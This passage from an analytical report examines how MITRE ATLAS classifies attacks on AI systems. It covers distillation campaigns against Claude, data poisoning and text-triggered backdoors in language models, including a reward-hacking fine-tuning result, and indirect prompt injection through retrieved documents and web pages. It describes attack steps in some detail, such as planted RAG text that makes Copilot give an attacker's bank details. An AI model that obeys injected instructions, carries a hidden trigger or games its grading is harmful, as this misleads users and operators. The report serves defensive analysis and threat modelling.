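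These findings are compatible with the weak results for membership inference. Copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, so a model's training data may contain the same sentences many times, while a private document may appear only once. Repetition makes text easier to extract, although text that appears once may still be extractable.

ATLAS has no sub-technique for extracting a book from a model under Exfiltration via AI Inference API. Invert AI Model is the closest, but MITRE describes it as relying on confidence scores, and extracting a book requires only the model's text output. A separate Exfiltration technique, LLM Data Leakage, covers prompts that make a language model disclose sensitive information.

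### The distillation campaigns against Claude

A competitor can benefit from a model without having its exact parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

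In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of sending more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of these queries to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as a training signal.

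According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told US senators in a letter of 10 June that operators linked to Alibaba had sent about 28.8 million queries through some 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns and named seven companies in all, giving figures for five of them.

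| Company | Period in 2026 | Queries | Accounts mentioned | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | A fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 for requests relayed in one ten-day period | Passing its own customers' requests to Claude and saving some of the answers |
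| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure | Relaying selected customers' requests |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in ten days | Using Claude to clean up reasoning it had already captured |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Replaying its own users' conversations through Claude |

Most of these campaigns sought Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before answering, because a model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Claude's API withholds the raw reasoning and returns a reference, which it uses to look up the reasoning in later requests. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and prompted Claude in new sessions to turn them back into the full text. Another company, which Anthropic doesn't identify, tried to elicit the reasoning in more than 12,000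 different ways, each in its own request. Most failed, and the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, while the customers believed that Moonshot's own model, Kimi, was answering them. One request came from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who was analysing surveillance data. SenseTime instead bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

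### Recognising the queries

If all 25,000 accounts in the June letter had been active throughout the 45 days, each would have averaged about 26 queries a day, which a busy person could send. On the peak day of Alibaba's later campaign, the average was closer to 850 per account. No person would type that many, though a company's software might send them.

The content of a single query is not much help either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Volume and coordination revealed the campaigns, as variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting one narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic.

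Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. By September, Anthropic was trying to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, because banning them one at a time achieved little. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. That second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correctly identified network of accounts may serve more than one organisation.

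Other defences reduce the value of the answers. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes a captured transcript less useful for training. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can no longer edit the messages that precede the reasoning, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. US security agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, much as Wallace and colleagues did with their translator. The agencies report that Chinese companies test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Altered answers could also reach honest customers flagged by mistake.

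### What others have said about the accusations

According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its main model. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Shen reported that researchers outside the dispute saw no evidence for the accusation, and that some credited Kimi K3 with technical innovations of its own (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

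*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in June in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, quotes Tian Feng, the former dean of a SenseTime research institute. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. He is right that it's common, and Anthropic agrees, but this doesn't address the fake accounts. Anthropic later named SenseTime too. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when the article was published.

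The NSA, CISA and FBI set out the US government's case in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name six companies, adding StepFun to Anthropic's list of seven and leaving out Xiaomi and SenseTime. They report that the companies distilled variants of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

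Parts of this case are careless. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's first release. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI offers for free. The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development, but the number of queries alone doesn't show how much the resulting data improved a model.

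Anthropic's account is more detailed and more persuasive about who sent the queries. The researchers' objection in July came before the September disclosures. Still, Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, and outsiders can't check its logs. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research produced significant gains with fewer queries than these campaigns used. That makes a benefit likely but doesn't show how much any of the seven companies gained.

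### Two entries for one procedure

MITRE links such campaigns to Exfiltration. Its entry for services that resell access to AI models mentions Exfiltration via AI Inference API "via distillation" and cites Anthropic's February post. But ATLAS also describes the same procedure under AI Attack Staging, in Train Proxy via Replication.

The two descriptions share the two full sentences that set out the procedure.

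| | Train Proxy via Replication | Extract AI Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | AI Attack Staging | Exfiltration |
| Procedure | Train a copy on the target's answers | Train a copy on the target's answers |
| Purpose | Crafting adversarial data with the copy | Avoiding the fee per query; stealing intellectual property |
| Maturity | Demonstrated | Realized |

Someone watching the queries can't tell whether the attacker wants to sell a rival service or prepare adversarial inputs. The 4.5 million sentences that Wallace and colleagues sent to commercial translators would have looked the same if the researchers had wanted to sell a cheap rival service. An attacker might also use one copy for both purposes, or decide only after training it. The number of queries is a hint, since few people would collect 151 million answers just to prepare some adversarial inputs, but it doesn't help with a small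 classifier that an attacker can copy with a thousand queries. When traffic is relayed, the prompts come from people who had no intention of copying anything.

MITRE could reply that ATT&CK also sorts actions by intent. When someone logs in with a stolen password, the log entry doesn't show whether they want a first foothold or higher privileges, so analysts have to infer that from what happened before and after. Anthropic did much the same when it traced accounts to companies that build competing models. The purpose also affects the response, because a stolen product may call for a lawsuit, while a proxy built for evasion calls for a search for adversarial inputs.

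This is a good reason to have two tactics, but not to have two entries. ATLAS normally gives a technique a single entry even when, like phishing, it serves several tactics. Valid Accounts has one entry, under Initial Access and Privilege Escalation, and so does Evade AI Model, under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. If MITRE treated copying a model the same way, an analyst could record the copying before knowing its purpose.

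The split also makes the maturity labels misleading. A reader who sees only Train Proxy via Replication learns that security specialists have demonstrated the procedure, but not that real attackers use it, which is recorded in the other entry. Each label is correct for its entry's purpose, but a defender deciding whether to limit queries needs to know about the procedure, whatever its purpose.

### From access straight to exfiltration

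Most of these attacks need little or no staging. An attacker can recover the logistic regression model's parameters by sending four ordinary inputs, without building a proxy, crafting adversarial inputs or verifying the attack beforehand. Distillation does involve training a model, which resembles staging, but the attacker does this only after collecting the target's answers.

Shadow models for membership inference are an exception, because an attacker must have them before interpreting the target's answer. MITRE mentions that an attacker could obtain one through Train Proxy via Replication. The 12,000 trial requests for Claude's reasoning are another exception, since they were also preparation. They resemble Verify Attack, except that each success already gave the company some of what it wanted.

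Attacks of this kind are a slightly awkward fit for Exfiltration, which MITRE describes mainly as getting data out of a victim's network, over a channel the attacker controls or an alternative one. Here the owner's service sends out the answers, and what the attacker obtains, such as a weight or the fact that a patient's record was in the training data, may not appear in any of them. Still, the attacker's goal is to take something of value, and no other tactic describes that better.

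The access step can even be missing. SenseTime bought Claude's answers to queries that other people had sent, so Anthropic would find no SenseTime account in its logs for those conversations.

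## Poisoned training data and altered models

Unlike extraction, poisoning changes the model, so the victim runs one that behaves partly as the attacker wants. The attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from, which ATLAS calls Training Data Poisoning, or edit the finished model, which comes under Manipulate AI Model.

### A problem inside a problem

Someone who crafts an adversarial example leaves the parameters θ alone and searches for an input. A poisoner searches for training data, and the victim then calculates the parameters from it. If D is the victim's own data and P is what the attacker adds, training produces

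θ(P) = the θ that minimises the sum of L(θ, x, y) over all examples (x, y) in D and P

and the attacker's problem is

max A(θ(P)), over all P that the attacker can insert

where A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker, for instance by the share of malicious files it accepts. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation, because the attacker can't score any choice of P without solving the victim's problem first. With a large model, that would take a full training run for each candidate, and the attacker seldom knows D. Attackers can get around this by experimenting on smaller models of their own.

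A toy malware classifier illustrates the two levels. It gives each file a suspicion value, and training sets the threshold halfway between the average of the harmless files and the average of the malicious ones. The harmless training files have values of 1, 2 and 3 and the malicious ones 7, 8 and 9, so the threshold is 5. The attacker has a malicious file with a value of 5.5, which the classifier would flag. If the attacker adds a training file with a value of 10, labelled harmless, the harmless average rises from 2 to 4 and the threshold rises to 6, so the classifier classifies the malicious file as harmless.

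This attack depends on a false label, which a careful reviewer might catch, but the attacker can get the same result with a correct label. A malicious file with a value of 16, labelled malicious, raises the malicious average from 8 to 10 and again raises the threshold to 6. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. Checking the labels won't reveal it, though a filter for unusual values might.

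Attackers can reach training data in several ways. MITRE notes that companies often hire outside services to label private datasets, and an attacker can change the labels there. Attackers can also exploit badly protected storage. A misconfigured server at Clearview AI, which makes a facial recognition tool for police, let anyone register an account for its private code repository, where a researcher found keys to cloud storage containing 70,000 video samples. MITRE concludes that a criminal with access to the training data could have caused any misclassification they wanted. To do so, they would have needed permission to change the files as well as read them.

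### What poisoners want

In an availability attack, the poisoner tries to make the model perform badly overall. If the file labelled harmless had a value of 30, the threshold would rise to 8.5, and two of the three original malicious files would pass as harmless. The victim would probably notice, because the model would fail ordinary tests.

A targeted attack is harder to notice. With the threshold at 6, the toy classifier still classifies all six original files correctly but misclassifies the one file the attacker cares about. A backdoor is even harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. It is also more flexible because the attacker can add the trigger to many different inputs.

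In another ATLAS technique, Erode Dataset Integrity, attackers damage a dataset so that people stop trusting it or waste time correcting it. Their success doesn't depend on θ, the parameters a model learns, so only the outer half of the problem remains.

### From a poisoned sample to a triggered input

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, planted a backdoor in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The experiment went as follows:

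1. The researchers took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to a corner of each, and labelled all of them 7.
2. They mixed these with 9,000 ordinary images of the same digits and with images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, all correctly labelled.
3. They trained the classifier on the mixture. Only the patch separated the mislabelled images from ordinary ones of the same digits, so the classifier came to associate the patch with the label 7.
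4. They tested it on other digits without the patch, and it almost never classified them as 7.
5. They tested it on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, and it classified 60.5% of them as 7. None of those digits had carried a patch in training.

In a real attack, the attacker would supply the images from step 1 and return at step 5 with a patched input. The victim would carry out steps 2 through 4. A backdoored model passes step 4, which is the kind of test a developer normally runs before putting a model into use.

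A trigger looks much like the printed patterns that fool face recognition, but the attacker doesn't have to search for it, because they created the weakness through poisoning and know what sets it off.

### How much poison it takes

Researchers have usually measured the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker needs to control. An attacker can gain control of part of many datasets gathered from the web, because these datasets are only lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the contents. If a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the contents, so everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets data that its creators never saw.

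In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to poison each of the ten popular datasets they checked. They bought domains themselves and counted the requests, which showed that people were still downloading the data. MITRE includes the work as a case study and gives 0.01% as the smallest share of poisoned data that sufficed for a successful attack, which is 40,000 items in a dataset of 400 million.

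The number of poisoned documents may be a better measure than their share of the training data, however. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens of text. The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly the same for all the models. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share needed fell by roughly the same factor. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset.

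One likely reason is that a good trigger appears in almost no clean documents, so training on more of them does little to weaken what the model learned about the trigger. It isn't known whether the number stays constant for the largest commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. But a developer can't assume that a larger dataset makes the poisoned documents in it less effective.

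### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even help the attacker. When Clarke and colleagues left the 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 out of the digit experiment, the patch worked only 9.8% of the time. They found the same effect in language models.

In one experiment, researchers instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

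In another experiment, the poisoned examples were bird names from an 1838 book that have since fallen out of use, and the clean examples were names from the same book that are still used. Earlier research had found that training on such outdated names can lead a model to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century.

| Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without clean examples | Rate with clean examples |
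|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B writes as if in the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| The digit classifier answers 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training doesn't explain the German result. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required, the model still gave no German answers. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. Removing the name Michael from the poisoned lists eliminated the effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all or none were poisoned.

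The researchers explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the strength of the unwanted behaviour is a + b, where a is the contribution of the task (continuing a list) and b is that of the trigger (the name Michael). Every poisoned example contains both, so training determines only that a + b = 1. Many pairs of values satisfy this, and the pair that results depends on regularisation, the part of training that favours small adjustments. In the researchers' account, regularisation favours the task. As an invented example, if training picks the pair with the smallest a² + 9b², then a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. When someone called Michael then asks for a short story, the task is absent and only b counts, so the unwanted behaviour barely appears.

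Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, so a must be 0. b must then rise to 1 to account for the poisoned examples, which means the name alone is enough to produce the behaviour.

The attacker still needs a minimum amount of poisoned data, however much clean data there is, and the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones, because unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor. Clean data isn't always necessary. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, learned to answer Michael in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone, and did so 74% of the time in one run.

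The effect was also smaller for harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the criterion for grading its work. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) explicitly asked for reward hacking, a method developers use to keep bad behaviour from spreading beyond the prompt. When trained only on these examples, the model gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, about as often as before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the data consisted of clean examples. The rate under a normal prompt did not change.

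Still, a developer who screens a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone may find nothing, then create a backdoor by adding it to a larger collection. Reading the examples wouldn't expose the German lists, which are correct answers to harmless requests. The developer has to test the model trained on the full mixture, and that test can find the backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger.

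### Systems that keep learning

Most models stop learning before people start using them. But if the operator keeps training a model on what users submit, any user can poison the training data and adjust later submissions after seeing how the model changes.

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, on 23 March 2016. Users of the forum 4chan coordinated to send it racist and abusive messages, and used its "repeat after me" function to make it repeat whatever they wrote. Tay soon wrote similar things unprompted to innocent users, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours of its release. MITRE treats the "repeat after me" function as the means of poisoning, but a chatbot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything. The unprompted messages are better evidence that Tay was poisoned.

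The attack on VirusTotal, a platform for sharing malicious files, was less visible. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks files and demands payment. Someone had used a program called metame to rewrite the code of a sample from this family in many ways, then uploaded the variants within a short time. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. Most did not run, yet several antivirus vendors began to classify them as the ransomware.

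MITRE's conclusion that the variants poisoned the data vendors' models use to recognise this family is plausible. But the case record contains no evidence that any detector became worse at judging other files, which would be the real test. A vendor might defend the classification, since a broken copy of ransomware is still derived from ransomware. Nobody knows who uploaded the files or why.

The people who corrupted Tay had to talk to it, so MITRE's record of the case begins with AI Model Access. Whoever poisoned VirusTotal needed to reach only a website that vendors take data from, not a vendor's model. MITRE files the upload under Initial Access and records no AI Model Access step.

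### Editing the model itself

An attacker who can replace a model file doesn't need to influence its training. ATLAS divides Manipulate AI Model into four sub-techniques.

| Sub-technique | What the attacker changes | Effect | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison AI Model | The weights | The model gives different answers, often only on chosen topics or classes | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | The layers and operations around the weights | The model loses an ability, runs more slowly or gains a backdoor | Demonstrated |
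| Embed Malware | The file that contains the model | Loading the file runs malicious code | Realized |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | The template that assembles the model's input | Hidden instructions accompany every request | Demonstrated |

The company Mithril Security used a method for editing a single fact to change a model's weights, so that its output gave Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. MITRE takes this as a sign that the change is hard to detect. That's a fair conclusion about general-purpose tests, but an error about the moon landing could hardly have affected a benchmark about toxic language. The researchers uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of the original's, and the site disabled the repository after they disclosed the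 exercise.

The researchers who found 54 vulnerable Android apps changed the architecture instead. They built a small network that detects a visual trigger, such as an object held up to the camera, and attached it to each app's model f, so that the combined model f′ worked like this:

f′(x) = the attacker's chosen output, if the detector finds the trigger in x; otherwise f(x)

The researchers left the original weights unchanged. They did not need the app's training data, only a general collection of images and several photos of the trigger, and they could make the change in a compiled model. They repackaged the app with the altered model, then checked that the app didn't crash and that the detector worked.

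MITRE added Modify Prompt Construction Logic on 31 July 2026. Some file formats for language models, including one called GGUF, can store a template along with the weights. The template combines the operator's instructions, the user's message and other parts into the text that the model receives. An attacker who edits it can slip an instruction into every request. The software that runs the model executes the template as a normal feature, so the attack requires no software flaw, and someone who compares the weights with the original's will find no difference. (Poisoning an agent's memory or the documents it retrieves also leaves the weights unchanged, but doesn't involve the model file.)

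MITRE recommends verifying the cryptographic checksum of every model and dataset. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Checking it works well if the user has the checksum of a version they trust, but it can't detect a file that was already poisoned when its author published it. A user who downloads Mithril's model and checks it against Mithril's checksum will get a match.

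### One backdoor, several columns

An attacker could publish a poisoned dataset of road signs, wait for a carmaker to train a classifier on it, and later put a sticker with the trigger on a real sign. The July 2026 release of ATLAS spreads this attack over five tactics.

| What happens | Technique | Tactic | What a defender can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker publishes the dataset | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Resource Development | Who published it |
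| The carmaker downloads it | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Initial Access | Where the data came from and whether it has changed |
| The carmaker trains on it | Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | Labels and unusual examples |
| The trained model has a backdoor | Poison AI Model | AI Attack Staging and Persistence | How the model behaves after training |
| The attacker adds the trigger to a sign | Insert Backdoor Trigger | AI Attack Staging | Whether the input contains a suspicious pattern |
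| A car's camera records the sign | Physical Environment Access | AI Model Access | Whether other sensors agree |

In the May 2026 release of ATLAS, Training Data Poisoning belonged to both Resource Development and Persistence. The July release kept it only under Persistence and added Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which covers datasets, models and tools for AI agents. MITRE's D3FEND still has an entry for *Publish Poisoned Models*, an older technique that covered only models and is no longer in ATLAS.

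MITRE apparently wanted to separate making poisoned data available from its effect on the trained model. This is sensible, but it leaves no good place for creating the data. In the revised record of the expired-domain case, MITRE files the creation of poisoned data to replace missing parts of a dataset under Persistence, although at that point nobody has downloaded the data or trained a model on it. Publication comes later, under Resource Development. In the VirusTotal case, MITRE instead files the creation of the variants under Craft Adversarial Data, a technique in AI Attack Staging, even though that technique is for inputs to a finished model.

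MITRE's classification of altered models also varies. Mithril's researchers and the Android researchers both altered their own copies before any victim could have received them. MITRE files Mithril's alteration under AI Attack Staging and the Android researchers' alteration under Persistence. Manipulate AI Model can fall under either tactic, but nothing in the two cases explains the difference.

MITRE's scope for Insert Backdoor Trigger is too narrow. MITRE lists the technique as applying only to predictive AI and describes the trigger as "perceptual", which suits a patch on an image, but the backdoors that Souly and Clarke studied in language models respond to text. If the trigger is a name like Michael, an innocent user with that name could also set it off without anyone inserting it on purpose.

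### Whether poisoning is staging

MITRE's definition of AI Attack Staging still gives "poisoning the target model" as an example. Strictly, that phrase refers to the model and not the data, and MITRE lists Poison AI Model under this tactic. But its description of that technique includes training the model on poisoned data, which also happens in Training Data Poisoning. One could call it altering the model when the attacker does the training and hands over the result, and altering the data when the attacker leaves poisoned data for the victim to train on. MITRE doesn't make this distinction, and the victim ends up with the same kind of model in both cases.

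A more serious problem is that the definition assumes the attacker knows the target system and has access to it, while a poisoner may have neither. Someone who buys an expired domain can poison a dataset years before a company decides to train on it, when the target doesn't exist yet and the attacker can't know who will build it. MITRE's record of that case includes no technique from either AI Model Access or AI Attack Staging. A sequence in which the attacker reaches the model and then prepares the attack doesn't fit this case, because access comes last, if at all.

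Some software that reads the ATLAS data reinforces the idea of a sequence. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has a 2024 copy that lists each technique's tactics in a field called "kill_chain".

Some poisoning depends more on the target. The German lists worked because the model that wrote them and the model that learned from them started with the same parameters, so a poisoner would need to know which base model the victim uses. The bird names came from a book and did not require this knowledge. Tay's attackers needed access to the chatbot itself.

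Persistence fits in one respect, since MITRE notes that the behaviour can remain in a model after the poisoned data is gone. But MITRE defines the tactic as maintaining a foothold, and an attacker who buys an expired domain to poison data has no foothold to maintain. Persistence describes a property of the result rather than the attacker's aim when making the poison.

There is a good case for listing poisoning under several tactics, even though this makes the matrix more crowded, because each placement corresponds to a different chance to stop the attack. While the poison is still on a public site, dataset maintainers can supply checksums of the original contents. Checking against these would expose a replaced image, but it would also reject pages that have changed for innocent reasons. When downloading the data, the developer can record where each part came from. During training, the developer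 can remove suspicious examples, and after training, only tests of the finished model help. A team that finds Training Data Poisoning listed only under Persistence may conclude that the problem begins once an attacker has gained access to its systems.

Listing a technique under several tactics would also make more work for analysts, who would have to choose one each time, and MITRE's own records already place similar steps under different tactics. Restoring the Resource Development placement would solve the clearest problem, since making poisoned data before anyone has used it is plainly resource development.

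Whether AI Attack Staging should be added depends on the attacker's aim. Planting a backdoor is preparation, because it does no harm until the attacker uses the trigger. Poisoning data to cause a targeted error is also preparation if the attacker plans to send a particular file later. An availability attack needs no later step because the poisoning itself causes the harm, as when people taught Tay to insult strangers.

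## Attacks on language models and agents

People changed Tay by talking to it, because Tay learned from its conversations. Most language models don't learn this way, but text in a model's input can still control the model for as long as the text stays there. ATLAS covers most of these attacks under tactics other than AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

### Injection and jailbreaks

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. In a typical assistant, this sequence contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts priority, but the model has no separate channel for commands, so it can follow instructions that appear in a retrieved document.

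In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and writes u. In indirect injection, the attacker writes part of d, and someone else's request brings it to the model. MITRE describes a 2023 case involving ChatGPT plugins, which could fetch outside content. A malicious website read through a plugin could take control of the chat session and steal its history. ATLAS also lists triggered injection, which takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs, such as an email arriving. It overlaps with indirect injection because it is defined by when the instructions take effect, not by who supplied them.

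An attacker might jailbreak a model by giving it a role to play, presenting the request as fiction, or starting with harmless questions and escalating. Prompt injection can be combined with a jailbreak, but it may not need one if the injected instruction asks for something the model would normally do. For example, an email assistant that routinely forwards messages for its owner may not need to be jailbroken to forward one to the attacker.

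MITRE lists prompt injection under Execution, which it defines as running malicious code. For agents, injecting a prompt is comparable to running code, because a model that follows the attacker's text may then run programs or send messages. MITRE also calls injection a possible "initial access vector" but doesn't list it under Initial Access.

The jailbreak technique belongs to Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. Privilege Escalation fits when the attacker gets an agent to use tools that the attacker has no permission to use. Defense Evasion fits less well, because that tactic covers avoiding detection by security software, and a jailbreak may be visible in the operator's logs. MITRE also counts changing a model's weights to remove its refusals as a jailbreak. Someone who does this to an open model on their own computer has no defender to evade, and the change is hard to tell apart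 from the Manipulate AI Model technique.

### From a draft to a planted document

To prepare an indirect injection, an attacker drafts the text, tries it on a model they can reach, revises it until it works, and puts it where the target will read it. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details. Without needing to take over anyone's account, an outside attacker has planted text that makes Copilot answer with the attacker's bank details and cite a genuine-looking file, so the employee sends the money to the attacker.

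Such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. Under ATLAS's definitions, an attack like this one can involve seven tactics.

| What happens | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds out which sources the assistant searches | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Reconnaissance |
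| The attacker learns which special characters and keywords affect the model | Discover LLM System Information | Discovery |
| The attacker writes and revises the instructions | LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development |
| The attacker writes text that will match the employee's question | Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development |
| The attacker tests the result on an accessible model | Verify Attack | AI Attack Staging |
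| The attacker gets the text into a source the assistant searches | RAG Poisoning | Persistence |
| The assistant retrieves the text and follows it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Execution |
| The answer refers to a genuine-looking file | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation: Citations | Defense Evasion |

The attack works only if the software retrieves the attacker's text and the model then follows it. If the software retrieves the text for half of the relevant questions and the model follows it two times in five, the attack works for a fifth of them. The attacker also doesn't know s or the exact wording of u, so the text has to work for many versions of both, much as a printed pattern has to work from many angles.

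Only the test falls under AI Attack Staging, and even that is uncertain, because MITRE's description of LLM Prompt Crafting includes revising a prompt until it works consistently, which requires testing. An analyst could therefore record the same test under either tactic.

### The same work in two columns

ATLAS puts similar attacks on image classifiers and chatbots under different tactics. Altering a picture until a classifier misreads it is Craft Adversarial Data, a technique in AI Attack Staging, while rewording a prompt until a chatbot obeys it is LLM Prompt Crafting, a technique in Resource Development. In both cases, the attacker studies a target, makes an input for it, tests the input and revises it.

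MITRE gives no reason for the difference in either entry, but the techniques' history may explain it. In October 2024, the security company Zenity launched its GenAI Attacks Matrix, which builds on ATLAS. Zenity Labs' announcement lists both prompt crafting and retrieval content crafting among the techniques that MITRE adopted from the matrix, but it doesn't explain the choice of tactic. MITRE added both to ATLAS in March 2025, almost four years after Craft Adversarial Data.

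One could defend the placement by arguing that a prompt is a portable resource, like malware. People publish jailbreaks that work on whole classes of models, and others can use them without preparing anything. Automatically optimised prompts can be portable too. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which MITRE cites, showed that strings computed on open models could also jailbreak commercial chatbots of the time.

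Adversarial examples can also be portable, so portability doesn't distinguish them from prompts. The strings that got malware past Cylance's detector worked on nearly every file, yet MITRE classifies that attack's method under AI Attack Staging. Prompts also don't transfer reliably between models. In the 2026 competition on indirect injection, attacks that worked on a weak model almost never worked on two robust ones.

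*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The higher success rates came from tailoring attacks to their targets, which AI Attack Staging is supposed to describe.

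The wording of the ATLAS entries also supports this. MITRE writes that in LLM Prompt Crafting, attackers "use their acquired knowledge of the target generative AI system", which is close to its definition of AI Attack Staging. The staging definition also mentions access to the target, which an attacker injecting prompts may not have. That difference could justify the separation, except that an attacker who makes an adversarial image entirely on a proxy has no such access either.

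### The predictive-only label

MITRE lists Craft Adversarial Data and all its sub-techniques only for predictive AI, perhaps because prompts have a separate entry. If prompt crafting covers inputs to generative models, the older technique can be reserved for classifiers. This division works for text but not for images, as the attacks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed.

ATLAS's LLM Prompt Obfuscation technique, in the Defense Evasion tactic, covers written instructions hidden in an image's pixels. But an image altered so that the model wrongly identifies a dog in it contains no instruction, so prompt crafting describes it poorly.

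The label may be a mistake. MITRE also lists Web Session Cookie, a June 2026 entry, only for predictive AI, although its description covers attackers who use stolen cookies to read AI chat histories and change agents' settings. Extending Craft Adversarial Data to generative and agentic AI would fix the problem with pictures without moving any technique to another tactic.

### Attackers who never query the target

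Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, describes a hypothetical company whose agent researches suppliers on the web. A supplier's page contains hidden instructions that look relevant to the task. The agent follows them, downloads a file and opens it with an internal tool. The page's author has never queried the agent and may not know the company has one.

None of the four access techniques describes this well:

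- **AI Model Inference API Access** covers an attacker who sends queries and gets answers. Here, the company sends the query and gets the answer. The attacker may have used an API to test the text beforehand, but that gave access to a different deployment of the model.
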